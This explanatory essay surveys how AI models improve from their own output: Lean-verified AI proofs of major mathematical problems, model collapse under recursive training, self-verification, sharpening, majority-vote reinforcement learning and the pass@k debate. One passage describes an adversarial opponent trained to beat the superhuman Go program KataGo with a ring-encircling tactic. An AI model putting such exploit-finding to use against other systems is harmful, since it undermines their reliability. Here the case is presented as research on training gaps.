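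Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library, a statement experts had examined long before. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

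Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge can't yet explain.

### What the models drew from the literature

AlphaZero was given only the rules, whereas the models behind these proofs were trained on vast amounts of text, presumably including much of published mathematics. The proofs are therefore not evidence that a small corpus would be enough, but they do suggest that the existing literature implied a good deal that nobody had worked out.

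The best example concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to formulate the problem, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no fatal obstacle in it, and believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the main ideas had been in print for decades, and the model did the work of following them through. Witten expects the other half to take much longer, because no comparable body of work exists to build on.

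Five physicists chosen by OpenAI have confirmed that its Lean proof, which is about a million lines long, addresses the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI has not published.

The origin of the ideas is less clear in OpenAI's first claim of this kind, made in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and an internal OpenAI model proved that they can break down under extreme conditions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the problem at the time. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two mathematicians accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

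### What a checker can't do

Finding a proof can be expensive even when checking it costs little. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. A single agent would need about a century to do that much work. Buckmaster and Alpöge put the cost of the computation at about $15 million, which is 50,000 times what Epoch's test allows per problem. When an attempt fails, Lean can show which step doesn't follow, but not whether the approach was worth pursuing.

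A learner can also fail to practise where it is weak. KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaZero's method, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Its main tactic was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

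The rules determine the value of these positions just as they do for any other position. But KataGo almost never formed such rings in self-play, so it had never learned to judge them. KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack, but newly trained opponents could still beat it. More self-play does not automatically reveal such gaps, because both players share them.

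In mathematics, Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to make sure that this statement correctly expresses the intended problem. A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match OpenAI's written version, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

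A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't establish how real water behaves. If the equations let a fluid reach infinite speed, they must stop describing real water before that point, and only measurements can show where. Most questions outside mathematics and programming are even harder to settle, because no set of rules determines the answer. If a model proposes a hundred treatments for Raynaud's syndrome, there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to reject the bad ones.

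## Models trained on their own unchecked output

Outside games, mathematics and programming, a model that trains on its own output usually has no checker to reject its mistakes. Such training can ruin the model, leave it largely unchanged, or improve it for a few rounds. The result depends mainly on whether the original corpus stays in the training data and whether the model can recognise a good answer more reliably than produce one.

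### How variety disappears

Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people and fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them. Two numbers describe the curve, its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We then throw the measurements away, draw 100 new heights from the curve, fit a second curve to those, and repeat.

The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. For any sample,

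average squared distance from the true mean = average squared distance from the sample mean + (sample mean − true mean)².

If the true variance is σ², the left side averages σ² and the last term averages σ²/100. The variance around the sample mean therefore averages 0.99σ². Each round removes 1 per cent of the expected variance, and since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds.

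Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing the sum of squares by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent, for example, leaves 99 per cent of the original. The variance grows enormously in a few runs, which keeps the average constant, but in a typical run it shrinks by about 1 per cent per round.

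This kind of collapse is slow when samples are large. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that it takes a number of rounds proportional to the sample size, so with a million heights it would take something like a million rounds. They also studied a simple text model that only counts words. By their formulas, a word that occurs once in the corpus has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round and an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten. A word that occurs 100 times will almost certainly survive ten rounds.

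Rare statements therefore disappear first, and some of them may be the most valuable. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, for example, depended on a few reports about patients' blood.

### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote continuations of passages from the articles, and each later model was trained on the continuations written by the one before it.

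When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, meaning the typical probability of the correct token fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 28. When they included a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

One of the prompts was about medieval church towers. The first model to train on synthetic text wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

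The collapse was probably faster because the researchers generated text with beam search. This method looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual wording was already scarce in the text before the next model trained on it.

### Keeping the original corpus

A learner with a fixed corpus can always keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference keeping the original data makes. They started with 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and they trained a new model on the result.

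The loss on held-out stories rose over the rounds when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to everything they already had. Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic collections still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. The falls in loss are harder to interpret because each model went through its whole collection once, so the later models trained for longer.

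The researchers also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to noisy data. Let c be the error of the first model, which trains only on real data. If each round's data replace the last, the error of the nth model is c × n, because every round adds fresh noise. If the data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise is divided by i, and its contribution to the squared error by i², so the error is

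c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. For an entirely synthetic collection that grows at the same rate, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum has no limit.

| Model | Latest synthetic data only | Growing collection, all synthetic | Original data plus all synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0c | 1.0c | 1.0c |
| 10th | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
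| 100th | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |

No later model is as good as the first, even in the last column. Keeping the original data limits the decline, but in this setting unchecked output adds only noise.

Keeping the original data doesn't always work well, either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. They also cite an experiment with a different image model and much less data, in which quality fell quickly even though the original images stayed in the training data.

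Later work mostly supports the main result. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies have found that adding to the original data instead of discarding it keeps the error bounded. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

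Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions in current use. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone is collapse, so the last column of the table would count. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only for error that grows without limit.

Some methods that avoid collapse also bring in outside information. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) accumulates data and restarts from the same base model in each round, so errors in one model's parameters don't pass directly to the next. But a strong labeller supplies verified answers to the synthetic questions, and those answers may account for much of the improvement.

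### Judging better than producing

A model can add more than noise if it selects from its own output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

accuracy of the answers the model approves − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 of 100 attempts. It then reads the attempts and approves 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving 32 right and 24 wrong. Of the approved answers, 57 per cent are right, which is 17 points higher than for all 100 attempts. If the model trains on the approved answers and learns to imitate them, its accuracy should rise by about that much. If it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, the approved answers are no more accurate than the full set, and it has nothing to learn from them.

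Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models by sampling 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, almost no method of judging gave the smallest models a positive gap, even though they answered some questions correctly. For at least some methods of judging, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

The type of question mattered too. On trivia, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was right 41 per cent of the time, and judging its own answers added less than a third of a percentage point. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against. Two-hop questions should suit this method better, because a model that fails when it answers immediately can often check the answer by writing out the steps.

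Sudoku should be an ideal case for a model that checks its own output, because a completed puzzle is much easier to check than to produce. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 per cent of small 4 × 4 puzzles, and 26 per cent of the solutions it approved were right. But the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing from checking, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

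The gains also ran out quickly. When models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were repeatedly trained on school mathematics answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Some of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came just from putting answers in the required format.

This is probably because the model removes the mistakes it can detect and keeps the ones it can't. Song and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the answering model and the judge separately. With the same judge, the gap shrank as the answering model became stronger, because its errors were harder to spot.

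No checker chose the training answers in these experiments, but the system was not completely closed. The researchers used correct answers to find the best cut-off for approval, and they put four worked examples in each prompt.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how training a model on its own unchecked output can help when, by the data processing inequality, it can't add information. They answer that the model already contains better answers than it usually gives. They use the term "sharpening" for training that makes the model usually give those better answers.

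Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the writing of many unreliable experts. The model was right far more often when it gave its most probable answer than when it picked answers at random, even though choosing the most probable answer uses no new information about the question.

Finding a model's most probable answer can be hard because the model builds answers one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow A, so each of those answers has probability 0.2. Only one continuation follows B, so that answer has probability 0.4. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but no efficient method is known for finding the most probable one in the worst case.

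Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, kept the one the model gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. This gain is relative, so an accuracy of 40 per cent would rise to about 48. The same model gained 12 per cent on logic questions but only 2 per cent on elementary word problems. Mistral-7B, another small model, gained 9 per cent on the competition problems, with a margin of error of more than 5.

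The researchers had picked combinations of model and test that already looked promising, and they reported results from the best copy saved during each training run. Finding the best copy requires the correct answers, so these gains are probably somewhat larger than a learner could get without them.

Sharpening makes a model worse if its most probable answer is wrong. In the experiments, choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, especially when the original model was poor at the task. Choosing the most probable sample also favoured short answers, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A short answer may leave out the written steps that would have led to the right result.

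The theory also shows that the less likely the best answer is, the more samples a learner needs to find it. If its probability is one in a million, the learner needs about a million samples. Huang and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of samples needed, but only when the set of possible models has additional structure.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can take a vote among its own answers instead of judging each one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *TTRL*, with a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Training then rewards the answers that match the label. The model trains on the test questions but never receives their correct answers.

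| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |

The AIME set has 30 problems from a hard American mathematics contest, so the best result on it is a rise from about 4 problems solved to 12. MATH-500 contains a wider range of competition problems. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The small gains on it fit the trivia result, since voting can't supply a fact the model lacks.

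The models learned more than the answers they already favoured. In one training run, the vote and single answers both became more accurate, so the labels improved as the model did. A model that trained on one of the tests also improved on the others. However, even random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score, so the Llama results are better evidence that agreement itself helps.

If training continues, the gains reverse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on the true answers. Voting did as well or better at first on three tests, but it eventually collapsed under every combination of settings tested. Agreement among the answers kept rising while their accuracy fell, so monitoring only agreement would not have revealed the problem.

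Suppose a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 64 votes will be right about 93 per cent of the time, but if it is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 4 per cent of the time. Training on the majority answer then makes that answer more likely, so the next vote is even more one-sided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this spiral for popular wrong answers and breaks it by checking answers with an outside tool.

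*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most likely answer, or that answer may be wrong. Sampling more votes fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes, so the system can intervene before the correct answer disappears.

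R-Zero, another method from 2025, also uses no human questions. One copy of a model writes questions, and a second copy trains on them with its own majority answer as the label, whereas in *Absolute Zero* a computer determines the correct result. R-Zero gives the first copy its highest reward for questions on which the second copy's answers are evenly split. These questions are the most useful for practice, but a majority vote is also least reliable on them.

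### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Like training on votes, training with a checker may only sharpen a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that it does. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often caught up or overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models use only lines of reasoning the original models already contained.

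All the experiments in this dispute used automatic verification. In mathematics, this usually means comparing the final number with an answer key, which gives the learner more outside information than a checker that only applies rules. If even training with this verification adds no abilities, training on votes is unlikely to add any.

An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves B. Its average score on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

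Through bad luck in training, a model can lose the ability to solve problem B. If it is right 5 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will be wrong about two times in three. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the crossing to committing too early in this way, on the basis of a small sample. It recommends sharpening the model on easy questions and preserving variety in its answers to those it can barely solve.

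### How pass@k can mislead

A high pass@k can overstate what the original model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23 per cent chance of producing the correct one in 256 attempts. A language model guesses better than chance, and it can reach the right number by invalid reasoning. Even when its reasoning is sound, one correct solution among 256 is of little use unless there is a way to identify it.

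The measure can also hide a real gain. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will nearly always all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof about 60 per cent of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

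This example shows why the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so almost any proof is "already present" in it if we allow unlimited attempts. But if we count only proofs that appear within 256 attempts, solving a problem that used to take slightly more may look like a new ability when the model has only become more reliable.

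### Later replies

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, from researchers at Nvidia. They trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems rather than only totals. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, including problems from a test it had not trained on. But as training continued, it also became unable to solve a growing number of problems it had been able to solve before. An unchanged pass@256 can therefore hide gains and losses of similar size.

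In another of the paper's experiments, the model learned only from cases where all eight of its attempts had failed. On difficult tests, its pass@256 still rose above the original model's. It had no successes to imitate, so it presumably improved because training made its usual mistakes less likely and other approaches more likely. This wouldn't work with the kind of reinforcement learning used on LittleLearner, where the model learned nothing from a problem unless at least one attempt succeeded. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle and claims that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome it.

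Researchers can also interpret similar numbers in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026) report in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take this as proof that the original model already had the knowledge. The high initial pass@256 suggests that the model could already reach most of the solutions, but the rise is what one would expect if training had added a few more. Signals inside the model that distinguish sound reasoning from mistakes hardly changed during training, which is stronger evidence for their view.

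*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) calls its result decisive, but the experiment cost about three dollars. Accuracy on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That is a fall from 20 solved problems to 19 out of 30, so a single problem may account for all of it.

What the model learned before reinforcement learning may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only sharpened models that had already trained on worked solutions to the practice questions. When applied directly to a pretrained model that had not studied those solutions, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suggest that such a model has to find its own methods, whereas the others mostly refine the ones they were taught. But 32 attempts is fairly few, and the original model might have caught up if given more.
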